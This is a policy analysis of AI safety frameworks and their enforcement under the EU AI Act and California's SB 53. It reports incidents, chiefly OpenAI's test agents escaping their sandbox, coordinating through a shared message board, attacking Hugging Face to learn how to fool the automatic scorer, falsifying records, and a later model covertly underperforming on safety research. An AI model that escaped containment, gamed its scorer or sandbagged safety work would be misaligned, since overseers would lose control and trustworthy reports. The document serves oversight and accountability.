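The EU's AI Act places duties on the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet those duties. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta has not signed.

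Under that chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. In the report, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions are what goes in the row headed "What would make it invalid" in a list of assumptions, and Barrett and colleagues found them missing from DeepMind's case.

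Measure 7.6 of the code requires an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. It gives five examples of such grounds. The illustrations in the second row come from the code.

| Ground for updating the Model Report | Illustration |
|---|---|
| A condition the developer listed in advance has come true | The model passes a test that the justification assumed it would fail |
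| The model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting change materially | Further training, access to more tools, or more computation per answer |
| Its use, or its integration into other systems, changes materially | A model sold for answering questions now administers servers |
| A serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one | Another company's similar model evades its monitoring |
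| New developments suggest the risk assessment was materially inaccurate | Researchers find a better way to bring out hidden abilities |

Under the code, a developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update must complete a full risk assessment and the new report before releasing the change. If the developer instead discovers a condition that calls for an update, it must finish both "within a reasonable amount of time". Once it confirms an update, it must give the AI Office access to the report within five business days, or up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report.

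Incident reports are due much sooner. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Office could hear about a breach within a week and then wait months to learn whether the developer still stands by its justification. DOE contractors have seven days after they declare a problem to answer the screening questions, and they must keep the facility safe throughout. The code allows a developer to proceed only while it considers the risks acceptable, and mentions restricting or withdrawing a model if they are not, but it sets no default for what happens while the developer is still assessing them.

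A developer must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if a model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it is as safe as a model already assessed. The developer must also assess the framework itself at least once a year, and the assessment must list any times the developer did not follow the framework, and why.

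OpenAI's governance framework restates these duties in slightly looser terms. OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" its report every six months, and considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not *materially* changed. The code's version of this exception omits "materially" and also requires that the model's tendencies and means of acting have not changed. If a model became more inclined to deceive but no more capable, the code would require an update unless another exception applied. OpenAI's wording might not require one at the six-monthly review. OpenAI's examples of grounds for an earlier update include serious incidents but not near misses. The document is only a public summary, so the full version that the AI Office receives may follow the code more closely.

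### Enforcement in December 2026

The EU's duties began to apply in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine developers until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own tests and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

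On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). By early December the Commission was planning to open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

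The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so specialists doubt that it covers these incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official said the Act could apply if a model broke out of its test environment and affected the EU market.

California has sued OpenAI, though apparently not under SB 53. At the end of September, California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to the company and said that the department was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on 16 November over the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during testing. California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)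 accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for public nuisance and under the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. A court could rule on those claims without deciding what OpenAI's framework required, so the case may not settle what SB 53's central duty means.

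The possible penalties differ greatly. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which the company would take in about every 26 minutes at that rate. The AI Act's maximum of 3% of annual sales would be about $600 million.

### Breaking, reinterpreting and rewriting a rule

A developer whose framework blocks a release can break the framework's rule, reinterpret it or rewrite it. Each has happened in older industries. Millstone's operator broke the rule on how long to wait before moving spent fuel, Mulloy reinterpreted NASA's launch constraint on the booster seals, and EDF rewrote its limit on cracked bricks.

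| | What happens to the rule | What the developer needs to show | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking | It stays the same and the decision goes against it | What went wrong, and whether the model is safe to leave in use | A violation, if the rule is in the official framework |
| Reinterpreting | It stays the same, but the developer reads it as not applying | That the reading fits the text and the rule's purpose, and came before the decision | Depends on whether a court accepts the reading |
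| Rewriting | It changes | Why the risk is acceptable under the new rule | Allowed, if the developer publishes the change and a justification within 30 days |

The categories affect what outsiders can find out. After a rewrite, outsiders can compare the two versions of the framework, but a reinterpretation may be visible only to someone who reads the framework alongside the system card. The categories do not rank decisions by danger, since a company might break a pointless rule without harming anyone, or openly rewrite an important one and make an accident much more likely.

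### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classed as High in cybersecurity, in early February 2026. For that level, the company's Preparedness Framework lists a requirement for safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before "large-scale internal deployment".

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

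The framework gives OpenAI some support. Its table describes the risk in one column and the safeguards in another. According to the risk column, a model able to get past OpenAI's own controls could undermine the company's handling of every other risk, and this danger arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The danger is the most obvious reason for wanting misalignment safeguards, so it is not absurd to apply the autonomy condition to the safeguards column as well.

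But the safeguards column contains no such condition, and another part of the framework counts against OpenAI. It lists claims a developer might make to show adequate safeguards against a misaligned model, starting with the claim that the model cannot act autonomously. This suggests that OpenAI was supposed to argue that its model lacked autonomy inside a Safeguards Report, with evidence for the Safety Advisory Group to assess. On that reading, the requirement still applied to a model that lacked autonomy, though the lack of autonomy could satisfy it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, also found the text unambiguous, and Gallagher names two other commentators who agreed with him.

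Under either reading, the decision depended on a factual premise for which the evidence was indirect. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks alone. That is a reason to doubt the premise, but leading a benchmark doesn't show that a model could run a cyberattack without direction, which is closer to OpenAI's definition.

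OpenAI's governance framework describes a more cautious practice for such cases. The company has treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out. If OpenAI had done this for long-range autonomy in February, GPT-5.3-Codex would probably have needed the safeguards under OpenAI's own reading.

The disputed requirement concerns OpenAI's own use of GPT-5.3-Codex, although much of the public argument was about the model's release. Whether OpenAI broke the requirement depends on how widely its staff were running the model and with what safeguards. Neither Nolan nor Gallagher reports this.

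This was a reinterpretation, and also a breach if the critics' reading is right. The timing weakens OpenAI's position more than the wording does, because OpenAI could have corrected the ambiguous sentence before the release but instead explained its reading in the system card for the model that benefited from it. Gallagher adds that OpenAI said in the card's introduction that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

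### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the earlier evaluations

On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, Gemini 3's mode for difficult reasoning problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

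The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations for the Deep Think update. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had also run further safety evaluations and that these supported the launch. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro seven days after the Deep Think update, with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model, and that for a week the public had been using a frontier model whose evaluations Google had not published.

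Google's first answer resembles a common mistake in change screening, where an engineer judges a replacement to be like for like by its name. Whether the old evaluations still described what users could do with the new version matters more than whether the underlying model was the same. The EU code lists more computation per answer among the changes that can undermine a Model Report, so a mode that lets a model run for longer on each answer could need a new assessment even if the model itself had not changed.

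Google's commitment, as quoted, depends on a material increase in performance, and it is hard to call the increase immaterial when the score on abstract puzzles has more than doubled. Part of the rise may have come from extra computation, since the comparison is between a special mode and an ordinary model. A high score on these puzzles also does not show that a model can help someone build a weapon.

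If Google completed the additional evaluations before the launch, it kept the commitment, which as quoted requires new evaluations but does not mention publishing them. If it relied on the old evaluations, it broke the commitment or stretched the meaning of an update. Google's two answers support different conclusions, and it could have settled this by publishing the results with their dates. SB 53 might also apply, because it requires a report no later than the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. If Gallagher's inference is right, Google's report came a week late.

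### xAI's honesty threshold and Grok Code Fast 1

xAI's case involves a number. In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, the company published a full version of its Risk Management Framework. Gallagher reports that it barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

xAI's reason was that the model was for coding, so the threshold did not apply. This has some sense to it, because programmers seldom ask a coding tool the kind of question that such a test contains. They do, however, rely on it to report truthfully whether its code works and which files it changed. Gallagher argues that loss of control is if anything a greater danger with models that act on a user's behalf, as coding models do. xAI could have supported its exemption by measuring how often Grok Code Fast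 1 misreported its own work. Gallagher mentions no such test.

The threshold, as she describes it, had no exception for coding models, which makes this the clearest breach of the four. xAI called it a question of scope, but it was relying on an unwritten exception within a week of writing the limit, so it had either drafted the limit carelessly or not consulted it. California could not have acted because SB 53 was not yet in force.

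xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit. That is compliance, but with almost no margin. If the test had 1,000 questions, a model that really lied 51% of the time would score 49% or lower in roughly one run in ten. The EU code requires developers to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, partly to allow for uncertain measurements. A company that wanted to be confident of staying under 50% would have to aim for a measured score of about 47%.

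### Anthropic's version 3.0 and the pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to consist of promises that if a model reached a given ability, the company would have a given safeguard in place or pause. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause development if Anthropic could not meet its safety thresholds.

Gallagher quotes the reasons given by two of its leading figures. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

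Karnofsky's argument deserves more weight than critics usually give it. If crossing a threshold would halt the business, everyone who tests the model has a reason to find that it falls below the threshold, and a distorted measurement may be worse than a softer rule. But Anthropic could have reduced that pressure by giving the measurement to people whom a pause would not hurt, rather than by removing the commitment, which makes the result matter less.

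Kaplan argues that if one company paused alone while less careful developers carried on, the pause might do little for public safety. That may well be true, but it does not show that Anthropic's own models had become less dangerous, or that other safeguards now provided the protection the pause was meant to provide. EDF also had a limit that stood in the way of operating, and it kept the reactor shut for 29 months while it produced new evidence about how much cracking the core could tolerate.

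OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows what a justification based on competitors could contain. It lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Gallagher describes no comparable assessment behind Anthropic's decision.

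Anthropic openly rewrote its rule to remove its commitment to pause, so readers can learn of the change without searching a system card. It may not have had a legal duty to justify the change, because SB 53's 30-day requirement covers a company's official framework, and Anthropic had put forward a separate compliance document as that framework. Even if the law had covered the older policy, Anthropic could have dropped the pause by publishing its reasons.

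### Who decides what a framework means

These cases show that a framework can fail to constrain a release at four of the largest developers. They do not fully support Gallagher's conclusion that companies allowed to write their own rules will converge on the weakest ones. The Midas Project looks for broken commitments, and her article does not count the releases that a developer delayed, or added safeguards to, because of its framework.

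Gallagher proposes that independent bodies should set minimum standards, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for company accounts in the United States. Without such standards, she argues, an auditor could confirm that a company had followed a framework with very weak requirements. The policy writer Dean Ball has defended SB 53's approach, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write the technical rules, but says this does not justify leaving them to the companies.

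The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex only needed someone other than OpenAI to say what a sentence meant. The NRC does this for reactor operators. For example, it corrected misreadings of the industry's guidance on calculation methods. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter have asked the AI Office to issue continuing guidance on how to comply with it. If it did, a developer with an ambiguous rule could ask the office how to interpret it before a release.

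## Decisions at OpenAI before and after the Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had seen warning signs since May, and had repaired the environment and restarted the tests only days before the incident. A few weeks after it, OpenAI had to decide what to do about Astra, a new model that might have reached "Critical", the highest capability threshold in its Preparedness Framework. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had concerned one sentence of that framework, but these events involved a series of operating decisions.

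Most of the dates come from the technical report that OpenAI released on 26 August. It is the company's account of its own mistakes, and it does not explain some of the decisions. For those decisions, the premise in the table's last column is an inference from what OpenAI did.

| Date | Decision | Reasons OpenAI has published | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Training continues after a team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | None | The environment still keeps agents apart and offline |
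| 27 June | On-call staff advise that the evaluation does not have to stop | None | The activity will stay inside the research network |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI repairs a shared service and restarts the tests | A list of repairs | Closing the known weaknesses restores isolation |
| 20–25 July | OpenAI stops the tests, then the models involved | Evidence linking its agents to the attack | Isolation has failed, so each restart needs its own review |
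| 7 August | OpenAI pauses some work on Astra | Preliminary tests and expert opinion | Work that meets stricter controls can safely continue |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run | New requirements are in place | Those requirements are enough for this run |
| 1 September | OpenAI judges Astra fit for release | Test results for the new safeguards | The safeguards make severe harm sufficiently unlikely |

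### Warning signs in May and June

The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. OpenAI ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the models off the internet. For the tests, it switched off some of the safeguards used in its products to find out what the models could do without them. Each agent, a copy of a model equipped with tools, was supposed to work alone.

On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on a shared internal service. By 26 May agents had found a way to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed both forbidden internet access and an agent using the messages. OpenAI does not identify the team or explain what the team did next.

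This was a discovered condition, because the sandbox was the credited control and it was not isolating anything. Letting training continue was therefore a decision, even if nobody thought of it as one. Continuing also made the models more dangerous. The unreleased research model that later drove the attack was trained while the messages and the internet access were available. OpenAI later found that out-of-bounds probing had increased during one of the training runs that produced that model, and that cheating had sometimes earned rewards.

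On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the shared service as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. Agents had gained administrator rights over the service the previous evening, though the responders may not have known this.

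One possible explanation for the advice is that alarms look normal during a hacking test. A responder who expects the test to set off alarms could make the same mistake NASA made when it came to see foam strikes as "in-family". But the exercises told agents to attack an assigned target, and the shared service was not one of those targets.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the leaders handling the next incident, on 5 July, did not know about the message board or understand what the messages meant. An internal team had seen messages in May, and responders had identified the board on 27 June, but this information did not reach the people who decided on the restart.

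### The restart on 7 July

Heavy activity by the agents knocked out the shared service on 4 July. Responders found that an intruder had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

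The repairs dealt with the parts that had failed, but a sound justification for continuing would also have named the premise in doubt, which was that the sandbox could contain a model this persistent. The agents had already defeated the sandbox by finding a flaw nobody knew about, so closing the known flaws was little evidence that they wouldn't find another. OpenAI did have some new evidence from 6 July, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. This showed that at least one route had closed, but also that agents were still looking for a way out.

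Before restarting, OpenAI could have set its strongest models to attack the rebuilt service, as it now does regularly. It also restarted without taking an obvious compensatory measure, which was to run these tests under the automated monitors it already used to read the reasoning of many models in training.

Another premise worth checking was that the exercises could be solved. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may be impossible. Agents stuck on an impossible task kept trying and moved on to methods the test did not allow. OpenAI later found that 93% of the exercises discussed on the July message board came from those 198. Setting them aside would have shrunk the test by 22% and removed much of the pressure to cheat. Nobody could have known the 93% figure on 7 July, but OpenAI could have counted the exercises its models had never solved.

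### Detection and shutdown

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied some private data. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the report's main revelations that OpenAI did not know about the attack.

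None of OpenAI's safeguards detected the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. An alert on 19 July, 54 days after the first internet access in May, started the investigation, but it concerned a different intrusion, in which agents had broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Investigators connected this intrusion to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement the next day.

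OpenAI then stopped far more than it had in early July. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research environment's outside connections. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July somebody found another version from the same family and shut it down. An operator that relies on a shutdown therefore needs to check that it worked.

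OpenAI also changed its default. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. After 20 July, each workload stayed off until a review cleared it, and even lower-risk cyber tests did not restart automatically. DOE has a similar requirement for its contractors.

### Astra and the rule on halting development

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Acting before the result was certain was the cautious choice, but OpenAI's next actions are harder to match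 to its framework.

| OpenAI's framework of April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard | Paused the Astra activities that did not meet new controls, and let others continue |
| Have sufficient safeguards during development | Added monitoring and stricter isolation, moving workloads to the new environments in stages |
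| Expect to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Classed Astra as Critical on 1 September, with the update still to come |

The framework's rule does not provide for a partial halt. OpenAI could answer that the halt lasts only until it has "specified" the safeguards, and that it listed stricter controls in the same announcement. On that reading, the halt could have begun and ended on the same day. Eleven days later, however, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had been defining the requirements over several weeks, and that a significant number of Astra workloads still did not meet them.

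The framework does not contain a Critical standard either. Its detailed examples of safeguards are for High, the level below. An outsider therefore could not tell on 7 August whether OpenAI had specified enough to end the halt. OpenAI had only failed to rule out the Critical level, so it could argue that the halt did not yet apply. Even so, the framework requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI *forecasts* will reach Critical, so uncertainty was not a reason to carry on as before.

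In practice, OpenAI read "halt further development" as "stop the work that does not meet the new controls". A good argument for this narrower rule is that a complete halt would also have stopped the safety tests, and OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the new environments. The weakness is that OpenAI applied the rule without first changing the published one. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the framework as requiring a slowdown, which matches what happened much more closely than it matches the framework's wording.

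### The two-week training pause

In its August announcement about pacing, OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for successful answers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) said this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

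OpenAI has given several accounts of the reason for the pause. In its announcement, it cited both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. The same day, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 1 September, it wrote that the pause had followed the incident and was meant to harden the training systems.

These reasons are compatible, but the difference between them affects how the pause compares with the framework. If OpenAI paused because its sandbox had failed, it was responding to a condition it had discovered, not applying the halt rule for Critical models. OpenAI gave no start or end date for the pause in either announcement. If the two weeks began soon after 20 July, they were over, or nearly over, before anyone concluded that Astra might be Critical. In that case, the two-week pause was not compliance with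 the halt rule, though OpenAI did keep some larger training runs on hold for longer.

### The restart and the release of Astra

On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that its largest planned training run would stay on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. It repeated this on 26 August, then two days later restarted a large run, apparently the same one.

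In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI justified the restart by saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place. This is a weaker reason than the one OpenAI had promised, because a requirement can be in place without working. The smaller runs may have produced good results, and the announcement includes encouraging tests of Astra, but OpenAI did not connect any result to the decision to restart.

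In the announcement, OpenAI also confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the framework's test for release. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities first.

OpenAI published two main kinds of evidence, the first about misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a reduction of about four-fifths. But a determined attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. This is not an estimate of the actual risk, because real attempts are not independent and other safeguards can block requests that the model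 accepts, but it shows why a refusal rate needs a pass mark. Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to set a threshold for each safeguard's effectiveness, but it did not give one in the announcement.

The other evidence was about Astra acting on its own. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym exercises in a simulated environment and left tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its product safeguards, went after them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but even if a model makes no attempt in 100 tests, its true rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, about 300 of every 10,000 agents would go after a forbidden target, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in July. OpenAI had also built the test around the July incident, so a model could pass it and still misbehave in a situation that nobody had thought to test.

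OpenAI stressed in August and September that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. The technical report is consistent with this, but it also describes how, on 19 July, a different unreleased model from the same family as Astra regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI pointed out that the two models had different late-stage training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour. Even so, a serious incident involving a closely related model is a reason to re-examine the analysis for Astra, and the EU code of practice lists an incident with a similar model among its grounds for an update.

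### Whether any published analysis covered the tests

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to agents that the company uses only internally if they substantially extend what its models can do. It also lets OpenAI select a version of a model for review during development if that version might cause severe harm. The framework mentions models that can bypass sandboxing and monitoring.

But it treats testing as a way to gather evidence about a model and does not examine the danger of running the test. OpenAI could also argue that the July research model fell outside its scope. The model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, few staff used it, and OpenAI never planned to release it. However, OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents, the abilities that let it defeat the sandbox. Putting such a model into an existing test environment was a planned change,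 and change screening would have meant asking whether anyone had tested the sandbox against a similar model.

The framework is also about much larger harms than the July attack caused. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An incident can cause far less harm than that and still show that an assumption behind the protection against severe harm is false.

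OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, as a High model, and its product version had several safeguards that the tests left out. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding the model in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during these exercises by a factor of more than 100. Readers could therefore learn little about the tests from an analysis of the product.

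OpenAI's legal compliance framework describes only general procedures. OpenAI may have assessed the tests internally, or in its confidential summaries for California. No public document seems to have explained why it was safe to run these models without their usual safeguards, so outsiders had no published explanation to compare the June and July decisions with.

### How critics and OpenAI interpret the incident

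Soon after the disclosure, AI safety experts argued that OpenAI's models had already reached the Critical threshold, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. If they were right, the halt rule should have applied from 20 July at the latest, 18 days before OpenAI raised the possibility for Astra.

OpenAI's technical report supports them. The company concluded there that agents working together could "successfully attack hardened production environments", and described the agents as finding unknown flaws without human direction. This is very close to the second half of the framework's definition. OpenAI nevertheless rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. It called Astra the first model it had classed as Critical, so the research model never received that label.

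The threshold describes what one model can do, and it still applies to an attack carried out by hundreds of agents because nearly all of them were copies of one model, and anyone with access to a model can run many copies. The framework also requires tests to use the best available software for getting results out of a model. On 7 August, OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the Critical level, and it should have applied the same standard to the research model. The practical effect of not applying the Critical label is uncertain because OpenAI shut the model down anyway, but with the label, OpenAI would have had to decide earlier what to do about other models of similar ability.

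OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It blames an unusual combination of impossible exercises, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their tasks, and argues that the safeguards in its products would have caught the behaviour. This is a better defence of the products than of the decision to test without those safeguards. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the early signs "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the accompanying article, it wrote that they "should have", which acknowledges that someone made a mistake, as "could have" does not.

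### The METR and Redwood assessment

OpenAI invited staff from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and examined roughly 1,300 records of individual agents' work. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

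OpenAI set the scope of the investigators' work, which covered 26 June to 13 July and left out the earlier events in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The 27 June advice falls within those dates, but the investigators asked about the agents. Their findings therefore cannot show whether the staff who gave that advice acted reasonably, or whether the August restart was safe.

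OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking online for solutions to their exercises. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. This matters for OpenAI's later decisions because, if Wijk and colleagues are right, keeping the solutions out of reach would not remove the agents' motive for attacking.

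They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it saw had affected the logs that its scorers and monitors use. Both statements may be true, since the falsifications were small experiments and the two organisations may have looked at different logs. But OpenAI now relies heavily on monitoring, so anyone checking that safeguard should find out which records a model can alter.

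The investigators had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse much of it, although copies of that model had joined the attack. They acknowledged that it could have misled them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected that this method would fail against a model that was seriously trying to deceive. Another commenter found the limits on access surprising, but noted that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice for more data. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators stood by their conclusions and took no payment.

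### The promised rewrite and a second escape

On 18 August OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). As of early December, the version dated 15 April 2025 still seems to be the latest. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

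Who maintains the framework is also disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's standards. The new process fills much of the gap that the July tests exposed, because OpenAI now assesses its safeguards during the research stage too. But the document describes current practice, which binds OpenAI less than a rule in its official framework would.

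The same announcement disclosed another escape. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training used a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* adds that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes.

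The escape came 23 days after the August restart, which had relied on the new network controls, at least one of which had a hole in it. OpenAI treated the forbidden internet access in September as a reason to stop, whereas training had continued in May after a team saw the same kind of access.

### Anthropic's breaches

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed security incidents involving their AI systems that summer, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). A Meta model under development hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its environment. The European Commission questioned Anthropic and OpenAI in November because both companies' models had escaped from test environments.

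It is unclear whether Anthropic revised a risk analysis as a result. The EU code may have required it to update its Model Report, but that report goes to the AI Office, so the public might not learn of a revision. Anthropic did file incident reports with the Commission, but a company can file one without reconsidering whether its safety argument still holds.

### GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research

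In November, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, the model it had judged fit for release, had covertly done worse work on safety research than it could have.

In August, OpenAI had written that it expected models to do most of its security work soon, and that this would let its safeguards keep up with more capable models. The finding undermines this premise of its safety plans, because the expectation is less reliable if models quietly do less on safety work.

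Under the Preparedness Framework, if a High or Critical model shows a tendency to undermine safeguards, OpenAI's safety argument for that model must hold up despite the tendency. This rule may apply because the model concealed its poor work on safety research, and the framework lists deception as one way of undermining safeguards. The poor work alone is not necessarily sabotage.

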